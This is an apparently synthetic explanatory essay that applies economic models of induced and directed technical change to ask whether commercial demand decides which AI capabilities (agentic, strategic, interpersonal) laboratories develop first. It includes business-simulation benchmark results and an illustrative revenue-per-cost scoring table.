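# How market demand steers which AI capabilities get developed first

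## The question and the terms it needs

Commercial demand may influence the order in which artificial intelligence (AI) becomes good at different kinds of work. Economists have argued since the 1930s that prices and expected sales affect which inventions people make, a hypothesis called induced innovation. The large AI laboratories are an obvious place to apply it, because they sell to customers and cannot train for everything at once.

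A laboratory with enough computing power for one more big training run can use it to help its next model finish longer software projects, or to make the model a better tutor or carer. Some of the work would help with both, but the practice exercises, the grading and most of the staff time would serve only one.

OpenAI has described a choice of this sort. Users complained that GPT-5.2 wrote worse prose than the older GPT-4.5, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes him explaining that the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "we have limited bandwidth here". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's computing power would not be enough even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant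 and an AI that solves hard problems.

Customers, investors and the laboratory's own staff can all influence such a choice. Customers do so by paying for the product and by using it. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes a "flywheel" in which computing power feeds research, research feeds products, and products bring in revenue. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, adds that signals from usage help the company improve the system again. A company that needs a great deal of outside capital has reason to describe itself this way, so these statements are better evidence of how steering could work than of how much it happens. Investors' influence may show in OpenAI's decision to shut down its video app Sora, which Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) connected with scarce computing power and a possible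 stock-market listing. As for staff, Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company first thought of Codex, its coding agent, as a tool for coders because many of its staff are "software engineers building for ourselves".

### Three kinds of capability

Agentic capability is the ability to carry out a task over many steps, using tools, with little supervision. A model shows it when it takes a bug report, finds the fault in a large program, writes a fix, runs the tests and keeps going until they pass. The evaluation organisation METR measures this ability with a "time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance falls to a chosen level, such as 50%. This length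 is the time a human expert needs, and the model may finish much sooner.

Strategic capability is the ability to choose long-range plans while allowing for how other people and organisations will respond. For example, a company needs it to set a product's launch price when a competitor will probably charge less. *Beyond Scaling* (2026), which introduces a test where models compete against one another in two-player games, describes strategic reasoning as requiring anticipation, adaptation and long-range planning, as well as getting individual decisions right.

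Interpersonal service skill is the ability to do work whose value lies in dealing with a person, such as support, teaching, care, sales or companionship. A maths tutor uses it to notice that a pupil understands the method but has lost confidence, and to offer an easier problem before going on.

Most jobs mix these. An account manager at a software firm updates customer records and prepares renewal contracts, which is agentic work. The same person also decides which clients to offer a discount, given what a competitor is likely to bid, and calms clients whose systems have failed. If a company announces that it has automated account management, it matters a good deal which of these parts it has automated.

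### Why execution and strategy come apart

Tests that put models in charge of a business suggest that carrying out a plan and choosing a good one are different skills. People often treat them as one skill when they speak of "agents."

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models a simulated cross-border shop, $80,000 of capital and more than 60 software tools. The share of tool calls that failed ranged from only 0.05% to 1.23%, yet 51% of all runs lost money. The best model finished with an average of $188,488, while a scripted strategy designed by human experts, using only information the models could also see, reached $436,195. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 wrote a working program to set its prices, but the program charged the same price for a product in every country, even though the model had recognised that costs differed by route. It sold 98 of 142 orders for less than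 they had cost to deliver.

The models ranked differently again on customer service. Claude Opus 4.8 turned 84% of buyers' inquiries into sales, the highest rate, but ran a weak business. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the most money and converted 57%. The buyers were simulated, and the task rewarded accurate product information more than warmth, so it measures only part of interpersonal service skill. When Pan and colleagues varied one practice at a time, careful replies added only about $5,600 to a shop's final worth, compared with about $63,600 for choosing products by evidence of demand.

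Many of the losses in *Business Arena* came from bad arithmetic or ignored regulations, not from misjudging a rival. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing how well models judge their rivals. It placed eight companies with identical resources in one market for 500 simulated days and had a different AI model run each, so every company's result depended on what the others did. A company's score was its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus its starting value. Only three models had a positive average: GPT-6 Astra (about $117,000), GPT-5.6 Sol ($98,000) and Qwen 3.8 Max ($8,000). A fixed operating rule that used no language model lost $47,000, which was still a better result than the other five models achieved.

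Rivals in these markets reacted to each other. Doubao Seed 1.8 followed DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices, sometimes discounting further, and its firm went bankrupt in 9 of its 24 runs. When Sol ran a firm in place of the fixed rule, that firm did about $132,000 better and the market as a whole about $90,000 worse, averaged over three simulated economies. When Astra replaced the rule, both the firm and the market did better. The best entrants made money, and several of the losers were the smaller models in their families, so the gap these results show between two skills should not be read as a limit on either.

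The choice of rivals also matters. *ERPBench* (2026) sets the same 100 business problems twice, once against opponents that follow fixed rules and once in a market of six AI agents, on the grounds that a model can dominate the rule-based opponents but lose its advantage among the agents.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) suggests a plausible mechanism. It treats step-by-step reasoning as a "greedy" policy, in which the model picks the action that looks best at each step. In a controlled setting where the model had all the relevant information, this policy often chose moves that scored well immediately but turned out badly later. Looking several steps ahead avoided many of these mistakes. In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, Wu and Hu (2026) use the term "strategic drift" for a related failure in long games of StarCraft II, where sensible local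 decisions never form a coherent plan. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to move money between the divisions of a company. All five scored highest on producing a plan that obeyed the constraints and lowest on judging how bold to be. The models were small or older, with one run for each of 13 scenarios, so this result is weaker evidence than the market simulations.

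### How a model acquires skills

A language model learns in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the technical description of a model the company released openly, mentions trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words). Such text contains computer code, sales letters, textbooks and relationship advice, and the model learns something from each. A developer can change the mixture, for instance by adding code, but it is much harder to teach the model one skill without the others.

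Later training is easier to aim than pretraining. One method uses human feedback. People compare the model's answers, and training shifts the model toward the kind they prefer. Another uses automatic graders inside a reinforcement learning environment, a simulated workplace where the model learns by trial and error. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at laboratories and at the start-ups that build these environments, describe how this second method works. The model might receive a copy of a spreadsheet program and the task of building a table of revenue by region. It makes many attempts, a program compares each with a reference solution, and training adjusts the model to favour whatever succeeded. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the model has nothing to learn from. The builders therefore look for tasks that the model already completes occasionally, so pretraining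 limits where later training can begin.

Demand can influence later training the most, because developers have to choose which exercises to write. Microsoft (2026) reports separate reinforcement learning "climbs" for its model MAI-Thinking-1, one focused on science and mathematics and another on code-heavy agentic work. Brockman gave Kantrowitz an example in which users' needs shaped the exercises. OpenAI's models did very well in programming competitions but had never been exposed to the messy code of a real company, so a team listed what was missing and built training environments to supply it.

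This stage has probably become more important. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of general capability grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began at roughly the time laboratories turned to reinforcement learning, though other changes in those years could also explain it.

Verifiability limits how far demand can steer development. It is how easily and reliably a person, or preferably a program, can check whether a piece of work succeeded. Karpathy's *Verifiability* gives three conditions for a task a model can practise. The model must be able to restart from the same point and make a great many attempts, and an automatic process must be able to reward each attempt. Fixing a bug meets all three conditions, but teaching a child fractions meets none of them comfortably, since nobody can undo the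 lesson and the real result shows up weeks later. Human ratings can partly substitute for automatic rewards, but a pupil's rating may measure how pleasant the lesson was.

Strategy has a similar problem. Karpathy lists strategic and creative tasks among those that lag. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) identifies three obstacles to training models for multiplayer games. The other players are hard to predict, and the model gets no effective feedback on its intermediate reasoning. Long games also diverge so much that their late positions cannot be compared, so estimates of how much a move helped are unreliable.

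Spending can, however, change how verifiable a skill is. Pan and colleagues traced each gain and loss in their simulated shop to the decision behind it, and they propose using those records for reinforcement learning. Brockman expects AI models to grade more open-ended work against written criteria, though he concedes that the quality of a poem is still much harder to grade than a mathematical answer. A laboratory that saw a large enough market for tutoring could pay for long trials with real pupils. How easily a skill can be trained therefore depends partly on earlier decisions about what was worth paying for.

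A skill can also improve through transfer, which occurs when training on one capability improves another. Brockman said that the technology beneath Codex had turned out to be "mostly not about code at all". The more transfer there is, the less it matters which skill a laboratory chooses to train.

### What "developed first" can mean

A capability may be the first that laboratories fund, the first to reach a given level of skill, or the first that companies sell widely. A capability that comes first in one of these senses may not come first in the others.

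Funding most directly reflects a laboratory's decisions, so the influence of demand should be easiest to see there. It is also the hardest to observe from outside, because laboratories rarely publish how they divide a training budget. Skill is easier to measure, but it depends on the difficulty of the problem as well as on spending. If coding improves faster than tutoring on equal budgets, demand may not be the reason. Comparing skill across fields also requires a common standard, such as the performance of a competent paid professional, because METR's measure, the hours a task takes an expert, does not naturally apply to comforting a bereaved customer.

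Sales of an AI product can grow faster or slower than the underlying model's skill. A firm can sell companionship to millions of people using a model that its developer trained mainly for other things. The reverse happened with coding at OpenAI, which, according to Brockman, had the best competition results but fell behind on making a tool that worked in practice.

### The rival explanations

Demand pull is the view that developers first build the capabilities buyers will pay for. Technology push is the view that they first build what the science makes feasible, which at present favours tasks that a program can grade. A third explanation, developers' own needs, is that they first build what speeds up their own engineering and research.

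Software fits all three explanations, because companies pay for it, tests can check it, and the people who build the models write code all day. Brockman said in an interview that training started with mathematics and programming because they offer a "perfect verifier", that OpenAI's staff had been building for themselves, and that the company had to pick the applications that matter most. OpenAI also wants an automated researcher to speed up the making of its own models. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar lists the strengths of GPT-6 Astra as computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, and any of the three explanations could account for most of that list. Cases where the explanations lead to different predictions are more informative. Tutoring and care are examples, since many people would pay for them but no program can easily grade them.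 Competition mathematics is another, since a program can grade it perfectly but hardly anyone buys it.

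## Economic models of induced innovation

### From expensive labour to large markets

The idea that prices steer invention began with Hicks (1932), who argued in *The Theory of Wages* that a change in the relative prices of factors of production (inputs such as labour, capital and land) spurs invention "directed to economising the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". He used this to explain why labour-saving inventions were easy to list, while the only clear example of a capital-saving one was wireless. Capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, so inventors had a lasting reason to save labour. Hicks also considered that labour-saving inventions might have drawn more attention because of the trouble they caused, or that the physics and mechanics of the previous two centuries might have happened to favour complicated machinery, but he thought neither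 explanation was enough.

Hicks called inventions prompted by a change in relative factor prices "induced" and all others "autonomous". He supposed that autonomous inventions would be evenly divided between labour-saving and capital-saving, though he allowed that scientific discovery might favour one type for long periods. The first statement of induced innovation therefore left room for technology push. Hicks also noted that a price change sometimes leads firms to a method that would have been profitable even at the old prices, had anyone known of it.

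In 1960 the economist W. E. G. Salter pointed out a gap in the reasoning. Firms want to lower their total costs, so even when wages rise, an invention that saves $1 million on machinery is worth as much to them as one that saves $1 million on wages. Higher wages therefore give firms no reason to look for labour-saving methods in particular. Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, quotes Salter and adds that firms in a competitive market hire each input until its last unit earns just what it costs, so no input is more expensive than any other relative to what its last unit earns.

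Rosenberg concluded that cost incentives explain little about which inventions come when, because they are always present, and that technical bottlenecks explain more. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, Frederick Taylor and his associates showed cutting tools of a new steel that could make heavy cuts at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous maximum of 18 to 22. Existing machine tools could not stand the strain, so engineers redesigned the machines' frames, transmissions and controls. The engineers were motivated by profit, but the new steel determined what they worked on next.

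Charles Kennedy answered Salter in 1964 by looking at shares of cost instead of prices. Suppose a firm spends 70% of its budget on labour and 30% on machinery, and can pursue one of two research projects. Project A would cut the labour needed per unit of output by 5% and the machinery by 1%, lowering total cost by 3.8%. Project B would cut labour by 3% and machinery by 4%, lowering total cost by 3.3%, so the firm picks A. If it spent equally on the two inputs, A would save 3.0% and B 3.5%, and it would pick B. The firm cares only about total cost, as Salter said, but it still tends to save more of whichever input takes up more of its budget.

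Kennedy called the full menu of such projects the innovation possibility frontier. For each rate *a* at which research can reduce labour per unit of output, the frontier gives the fastest rate *b* at which it can reduce capital as well. With cost shares s_L and s_K, the firm maximises

```
s_L × a  +  s_K × b
```

and settles where one more point of labour saving would cost it s_L/s_K points of capital saving.

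This only partly fixes Hicks's argument, because higher wages don't always raise labour's share of cost. If wages rise by 10% and firms respond by using 20% less labour, labour's share falls, and so does the reward for saving labour. Hicks's conclusion therefore holds only when firms find it hard to replace the input that has become more expensive.

William Nordhaus criticised Kennedy's frontier in *Some Skeptical Thoughts on the Theory of Induced Innovation* (1973). Firms in Kennedy's model choose a point on the frontier for free. Nobody does the research, pays for it or sells the result, so the model has no one who could respond to incentives. Nordhaus also doubted that the frontier would stay the same regardless of how much labour-saving research had already been done. Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023) criticised the whole 1960s literature on much the same grounds, arguing that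 it relied on ad hoc rules for the direction of technology and that the exact form of the rule largely determined the result.

Jacob Schmookler's *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) treats invention as a business pursued for profit, which depends on how many units the inventor can expect to sell. For example, inventors kept patenting improvements to the horseshoe through the late nineteenth century, while horses were widely used. When engines replaced horses, inventors stopped because demand had disappeared, although they still had ideas for improvements.

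Schmookler's main evidence was that patents on capital goods followed investment in the industries that used them. Thirtle and Ruttan (1986), in *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion of Technical Change*, report that a later study by F. M. Scherer confirmed this link for capital goods but found a weaker one for industrial materials. Scherer also explained differences between industries better when he added a measure of how rich each industry's scientific base was. Thirtle and Ruttan also warn that findings depend on the time horizon. A US defence study looked back 20 years from a set of weapons systems and found that military need had motivated most of the research behind them. Two studies for the National Science Foundation looked much further back and gave basic science a far larger role. Demand tends to look stronger over short periods because the science that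 made the work possible already exists when the period begins.

### Acemoglu's model

By the 1970s, economists had one argument that inventors work on what is scarce and expensive, and another that they work on what many people use. The two arguments can lead to opposite predictions. Daron Acemoglu combined them in a 1998 model, and *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2002) generalized it. Inventors in the model choose what to work on and earn profits from the result, which Nordhaus had found missing from earlier theory.

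The economy has two inputs: L, workers without a degree, and Z, graduates, though Z could also be capital or land. Each input works with its own machines to make its own good, and buyers combine the two goods. An inventor can create a new type of machine for L or for Z and then has a monopoly on it.

The derivation starts with how many machines producers buy. In the Z sector, output depends on the number of graduates, with exponent β, and on the quantity of each machine type, with exponent 1−β, where β lies between 0 and 1. Producers buy each type until the last unit adds just its own price to revenue. If a machine costs 1 and the good sells for p_Z, they buy

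```
x_Z = (p_Z)^(1/β) × Z
```

With β = 1/2, doubling the good's price quadruples machine purchases, because it becomes profitable to equip each graduate with more machines, while doubling the number of graduates only doubles machine purchases.

Next comes the inventor's profit. Facing this demand, a monopolist charges a fixed markup over cost. Choosing units so that a machine costs 1−β to make gives a price of 1 and a profit of β on each sale. Total profit on one type of Z machine is β × (p_Z)^(1/β) × Z, and the formula for L has the same form. Dividing one by the other gives

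```
profit from Z / profit from L = (p_Z/p_L)^(1/β) × (Z/L)
```

The first term is the price effect, a modern form of Hicks's idea. Inventors prefer to develop technology for the good that is scarce and therefore expensive. The second is Schmookler's market-size effect. Inventors also prefer the machine that more people will use. "Size" here means the quantity of the input that works with the machine, and money enters only through the price. If the two sectors start with equally advanced technology, the whole expression equals the ratio of the two goods' sales, so Kennedy's rule about shares follows from the model instead of being assumed.

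Prices themselves depend on quantities, however. More graduates produce more of the graduate-made good, and its price falls. The size of the fall depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between the two goods, which measures how readily buyers switch from one to the other when relative prices change. Suppose buyers give the two goods equal weight, and write N_Z and N_L for the number of machine types in each sector. Then

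```
p_Z/p_L = (Y_Z/Y_L)^(−1/ε)
Y_Z/Y_L = (p_Z/p_L)^((1−β)/β) × (N_Z × Z)/(N_L × L)
```

where Y is output. Putting the second line into the first and solving for the price ratio gives

```
(p_Z/p_L)^(1/β) = [(N_Z × Z)/(N_L × L)]^(−1/σ),   where σ = 1 + β(ε − 1)
```

The new term σ is the elasticity of substitution between the inputs themselves, here graduates and other workers. It is above 1 exactly when ε is. Substituting this price term into the profit ratio leaves

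```
profit from Z / profit from L = (N_Z/N_L)^(−1/σ) × (Z/L)^((σ−1)/σ)
```

When σ is above 1, a larger supply of graduates raises the reward for improving the machines graduates use, because the price of graduates' output falls by less than the market grows. When σ is below 1, the price falls so far that inventors turn to the other sector. When σ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel.

Research continues until both directions pay equally well. If a new machine type costs the same to invent in either sector, setting the profit ratio to 1 gives the long-run state of technology, and from it the long-run ratio of pay:

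```
N_Z/N_L = (Z/L)^(σ−1)
pay of Z / pay of L = (Z/L)^(σ−2)
```

### A worked example

Suppose the two groups start equal in number, technology and pay, and then the number of graduates doubles relative to other workers. These are the results for three values of σ.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price effect | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Market-size effect | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Profit from improving graduates' machines, relative to others' | 0.50 | 1.26 | 1.59 |
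| Graduates' machine types relative to others', long run | 0.71 | 1.41 | 4 |
| Graduates' relative pay before research responds | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Graduates' relative pay after research responds | 0.35 | 0.71 | 2 |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers, is 0.5, employers cannot easily use graduates in place of other workers. The good that graduates make becomes so cheap that an inventor earns half as much from improving graduates' machines as from improving other workers' machines, even though graduates' machines have twice as many users. When σ is 1.5, the larger market outweighs the lower price, and the inventor earns 26% more from improving graduates' machines.

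The last two rows show that the response of research raises graduates' relative pay in every column, even the one where inventors turn to machines for the other workers. When σ is below 1, better machines for the other workers make the other good more plentiful, and buyers then value the graduate-made good more. Acemoglu therefore distinguishes between improving an input's machines and being "biased" toward that input, which means raising its relative pay. In this model, new technology is neutral when σ is exactly 1. At any other σ it is biased toward whichever input has become more abundant, but it consists of more machines for that input only when σ exceeds 1.

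When σ is above 2, the response is strong enough to reverse the usual effect of supply, so graduates' relative pay rises as they become more numerous. Hémous and Olsen (2021), in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, describe the puzzle that prompted the model. Both the share of skilled workers and their pay advantage rose in the last two decades of the twentieth century, although more supply should normally lower pay. Earlier accounts had assumed that technology happened to be shifting in favour of skilled workers, whereas in Acemoglu's account their growing number helped cause the shift.

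These formulas assume that past research in a sector does not make the next invention there easier. Fuller versions add a parameter δ for path dependence, which runs from 0, where a lead in one sector gives no research advantage, towards 1, where the advantage is greatest. The long-run technology ratio becomes (Z/L)^((σ−1)/(1−δσ)). With σ at 1.5, increasing δ from 0 to 0.2 raises the graduates' technological lead in the example from 1.41 to 1.64. The threshold for the reversal of pay falls from 2 to 2−δ. If δσ exceeds 1, no stable balance exists. Research then ends up entirely in one sector from almost any starting point, and an early lead may decide which.

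### Why automation needs a different model

In Acemoglu's 2002 model, every machine is used by a worker, so the market for a machine grows with the number of workers who use it. A machine that automates a job replaces a worker, so the amount employers will pay for it depends on the wages it saves them. Higher wages therefore make employers willing to pay more for the machine, even if few people would ever operate it.

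Joseph Zeira modelled the buyer's side of induced innovation in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998). Each new technique lets capital do a task that labour used to do, and a firm adopts it only if labour is expensive enough. If a machine costs $25 for every hour of work it replaces, a firm that pays $30 an hour will install it and a firm that pays $20 will not, even though both know about it. Rich countries therefore automate first, which raises their productivity and widens the gap between them and low-wage countries. Inventors who foresee this have a reason to design for high-wage places and occupations.

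*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) argues that scarce labour encourages a new technology if the technology lowers the value of an extra worker, and discourages it if the technology raises that value. An orchard short of fruit pickers, for example, will pay more for a picking robot but less for better ladders, since it has fewer people to climb them. Historians such as H. J. Habakkuk, who argued that a shortage of skilled labour shaped American technology in the nineteenth century, were in effect assuming that the technology lowered the value of an extra worker.

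In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model an economy in which researchers can either automate an existing task or create a new one that only people can do at first. People have the greatest advantage over machines in the newest and most complex tasks. If automation outpaces the creation of tasks, employers need fewer workers for the tasks that remain, and wages fall relative to the cost of capital. Automating the next task then saves less, and creating a task that uses the cheaper labour earns more, so some researchers switch to creating tasks. Under certain conditions, this feedback keeps the two kinds of research in balance. If capital stays cheap enough relative to labour in the long run, however, the feedback is too weak and the economy eventually automates every task.

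The feedback also depends on how quickly researchers can change direction and how easy it is to think of new tasks. The model assumes that the same scientists can do both kinds of research. If one kind is much harder, wages would have to fall a long way before the difference in profit made up for the added difficulty.

### When the profitable direction is not the best one

Nothing in these models guarantees that the most profitable invention is also the most useful. Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* asks how far apart the two can be. It compares the mix of technologies that a market produces with the mix that a planner would choose if the planner could move scientists between two fields but could not change prices. For technologies 1 and 2, the comparison comes down to one formula:

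```
best ratio / market ratio = [ (μ1/μ2) × (1+μ2)/(1+μ1) × (1−τ2)/(1−τ1) ]^(σ/(1−δσ))
```

Both ratios are the level of technology 2 divided by that of technology 1. The μ terms are markups, the amount by which price exceeds cost as a fraction of cost. The τ terms measure externalities, which are harms to people other than the buyer and seller. A result below 1 means the market has put too much into technology 2.

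Markups matter because inventors compare technologies by profit, while the planner counts everything a technology adds to people's incomes. If two treatments do equal good, the one that sells further above its production cost will attract more research. Acemoglu mentions the melanoma drug Yervoy, which went on sale in 2011 at $120,000 for four doses and extended life by about four months. His estimates from company accounts suggest that firms selling treatments for existing disease charge about 2.7 times their costs, compared with about 1.5 times for firms in prevention. With those numbers, the bracket is roughly 0.50, and the exponent lowers it to about 0.43. The best ratio of curative to preventive technology would then be less than half the actual one, and he puts the loss at 5–6% of health-care consumption. He calls the markup figures "simply suggestive", which is fair because large health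 companies do not report prevention and cure separately.

In energy, the main problem is the externality. Petrol buyers do not pay for the damage from the carbon it releases, so inventors have too much incentive to improve petrol engines. If one counts only damage to the United States, the best ratio of dirty to clean technology is 0.44 times the market ratio, or 0.57 times with data over longer intervals. The best ratio falls close to zero if one counts damage worldwide.

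Automation also has a less obvious externality. Workers who lose their jobs tend to earn less afterwards, by about 15% in the studies that Acemoglu relies on. An employer who replaces a $100 worker saves $100, but if that worker's next job pays $85, society has freed up labour worth only $85, so the employer gains more from automating than society does. This lowers the bracket only slightly, from 1 to 0.93, but the exponent enlarges the effect, and the socially best ratio of automation to other technology is 0.82 of the market's. Without path dependence it would be about 0.88.

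Path dependence can make a distortion self-perpetuating as well as larger. Hémous and Olsen describe a model of clean and dirty energy in which each field builds only on its own past inventions. While fossil fuels dominate, a better component for a solar panel has a much smaller market than a better component for a fossil-fuel power station, so inventors improve fossil technology and fossil fuels stay dominant. A carbon tax or a subsidy for clean research can end this cycle. If the two kinds of energy are close enough substitutes, the policy can be temporary, because clean technology eventually has the larger market and attracts inventors without support. Delay makes the policy more costly because the gap between the two technologies widens every year.

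Acemoglu also discusses influences that he does not try to measure. Researchers may prefer work that builds a reputation, and a whole industry can follow a fad. His example is AI, where he thinks researchers have prized matching human performance and so put too much effort into automation and too little into tools that help people work. This explanation depends on what researchers admire, so it could be true even if customers had little to do with the result.

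There is still a good case for leaving the direction of invention to the market. Firms that choose badly lose their own money and usually find out quickly, whereas officials can support a failing technology for years. Acemoglu cites two reviews of failed government attempts to pick winners. He also cites the science writer Matt Ridley, who argues that invention proceeds by small cumulative steps that official direction tends to disrupt. The record of directed research is mixed at best. One study Acemoglu cites found that traditional US Defense Department research contracts had become less effective, while contracts that left the topic more open produced more successful inventions. Another found that recent Chinese industrial policy had not raised firms' productivity. A government with the power to redirect research also attracts companies that want protection from new competitors.

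Acemoglu accepts much of this. His model assumes that private firms are best placed to experiment, and he limits his proposals to distortions that a government could measure without predicting which technology will work. That is a fair answer for energy, where the damage from carbon is large and does not depend on who invents what. It is much weaker for automation, because a badly designed correction could easily reduce consumption by more than the distortion does. He estimates the loss from the distortion at about 1% of consumption, or 0.2% if only half of workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

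In health care, the disagreement is about whether high markups reflect how much patients value a drug. If patients pay a lot for a late-stage drug because they value it highly, high profits may be steering researchers toward roughly the right work. Acemoglu thinks US prices are high partly because employers' insurance and Medicare pay the bill and regulation is weak. If so, the profit reflects the payment system more than the drug's value to patients.

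## What the models predict for AI laboratories

An AI laboratory choosing its next training project, much like an inventor in Acemoglu's model, compares what each direction would earn with what it would cost. AI can help workers with their tasks and also do some of them itself, so the wages an employer would save are a natural first estimate of what a capability could earn.

### A score for each capability

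The score below sets out this comparison. It is this text's own illustration, and there is no evidence that any laboratory uses it.

```
         wage bill × share of the work AI could do × share of value the developer collects
score =  ---------------------------------------------------------------------------------
                             cost of reaching a usable level
```

The first term, the wage bill, is the number of workers in a market multiplied by their average pay. The second term excludes work that the capability cannot do. The third is appropriability, the share of the value that the developer collects. If AI saves an employer $100 in wages and the developer charges $10 for it, that share is 10%.

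A laboratory pays to train a model once, however many customers use it. *AI and Scale* (2026) builds a model of automation around such fixed costs and applies it to computer vision. In that application, differences in scale account for about 63% of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over people.

The employment and pay figures in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) and describe the United States in May 2025. All the shares and costs are assumptions.

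| | Software developers | General and operations managers | Customer service representatives | Home health and personal care aides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main capability | Agentic | Strategic | Interpersonal | Interpersonal |
| Jobs | 1,687,890 | 3,503,020 | 2,595,750 | 4,305,810 |
| Mean annual pay | $148,100 | $134,940 | $46,590 | $36,120 |
| Wage bill | $250.0bn | $472.7bn | $120.9bn | $155.5bn |
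| Share of the work AI could do (assumed) | 50% | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Share of value the developer collects (assumed) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Possible revenue per year | $12.5bn | $14.2bn | $6.0bn | $1.6bn |
| Cost, with software as 1 (assumed) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score** | **12.5** | **2.8** | **3.0** | **0.8** |

On these assumptions software comes first by a wide margin, customer service and management are almost level, and care comes last.

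The wage bills are rough estimates. The Bureau includes part-time jobs but calculates annual pay as if everyone worked 2,080 hours a year, which probably inflates the figure for care aides. It also leaves out the self-employed and people who work for private households, so it misses carers whom families hire directly. A larger problem is that a wage bill only covers work that somebody already pays for. Many people who would never hire a tutor or companion might buy a cheap artificial one, and the score leaves them out.

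### Which assumptions change the order

Managers' strategic work would come first, with a score of 14.2, if training for it cost no more than training for software. Its break-even cost is 1.13 times that of software. Counting all 11.1 million people in management occupations, whose wage bill is about $1.6 trillion, raises the break-even to 3.9. The assumed cost of 5 is not far above that, and nobody outside the laboratories knows the true figure.

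For services, suppose that one training effort could serve both customer service and care. The possible revenue is then $7.6 billion a year, and the break-even is

```
software revenue / service revenue = 12.5 / 7.6 = 1.64
```

Software agents come first as long as they cost less than 1.64 times as much to develop as service skills. The table assumes they cost half as much. The next table shows how changing one assumption affects the break-even ratio.

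| Change | Software comes first if its cost is below this multiple of the cost of service skills |
|---|---|
| None | 1.64 |
| Leave out care aides | 2.07 |
| AI can do 50% of care aides' work | 0.90 |
| Developers collect 20% of the value in services | 0.82 |

The third row gives software and services the same share of work and the same share of value, so only the wage bills differ. Software then has to be about 10% cheaper than service skills to come first. Programmers' high pay is not enough to put software ahead, because the two service occupations have a combined wage bill of $276 billion. Software's lead in revenue comes from the assumption that AI can do little of a care aide's job, since a language model cannot wash or dress anyone. That assumption would no longer hold if there were a capable and affordable household robot.

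The share of value that developers collect could change sooner. If competition cut their share in software from 10% to about 3%, and nothing else changed, service skills would become as attractive to develop as software skills, even at twice the cost. This is plausible because a company can test two coding agents on the same problems and buy the cheaper one if both pass.

### Shared pretraining and transfer

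The score treats each capability as a separate project, but a laboratory builds them all on the same pretrained model. Once it has paid for pretraining, only the additional cost of each skill matters, and for some skills that is close to zero. A model pretrained on millions of conversations can already chat fairly well. If turning it into a companion cost only a tenth as much as training a software agent, a companion market worth $1 billion a year would score 10, not far behind software. A skill can therefore reach customers early even if the laboratory never made it a priority.

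Transfer adds to the numerator of the score, because training for one skill can also earn money in other markets. If training software agents also brought in 20% of the possible revenue from management and services, the value of the software project would rise from $12.5 billion to $16.9 billion a year, and the break-even against services would rise from 1.64 to 2.2. But if training in service skills carried over to the other two markets just as well, the break-even would fall to 1.3. Transfer therefore helps software keep its lead only if coding skills carry over to other work more than other skills carry over to coding. Brockman's remark that the technology beneath Codex was mostly not about code suggests that coding skills do carry over, but not whether they carry over better than other skills.

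In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which doing a task produces data that help to automate it and can also help to automate related tasks. They prove that any connection between tasks, however weak, is enough for automation to reach all of them eventually, though this can take a very long time, with people still doing many tasks far into the future. If this is right, demand has more influence on the order in which AI learns tasks than on which tasks it can ever learn. The model also implies that markets generally collect the wrong mix of data, because a firm ignores the value of its data for tasks that it does not sell.

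### Data from products already on sale

The flywheel that OpenAI describes favors whatever already sells. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a similar loop for general-purpose AI, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that it could be stronger for agents than for older uses of data. A shop that predicts its sales gains less and less from each new month of records, but agents may keep improving with data long after a person would have stopped learning, and a firm can copy each improvement to all of them at once.

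How much a product improves from being used depends on what its data record. A coding agent's data show whether the tests passed and whether the customer kept the code. A companion app may collect far more conversation, but its data may not show whether users became less lonely. Companion apps would therefore improve more slowly than coding agents with equal sales, or improve mainly at keeping people talking.

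Experience with a model can also tie customers to its supplier. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that adapts a developer's model for its own users. What the company learns about that model gives it a reason to stay, but a weaker one if the knowledge also works with a rival's model. The paper is about which firm wins a market, so it bears only indirectly on which capabilities get developed first. A laboratory with loyal customers in software has a safer return on its next improvement there than on a first attempt at tutoring.

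### Where success is easy to check

Verifiability affects the bottom of the score. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the ease of training AI for a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei's conditions include quick checks that can be run in large numbers, which Karpathy's conditions also imply. Wei also requires that everyone agree on what a good solution is, that the result of a check closely track quality, and that it rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Preparation can make checking easier. Reading someone else's code for mistakes is slow, but once somebody has written good tests, a computer can check any number of attempts.

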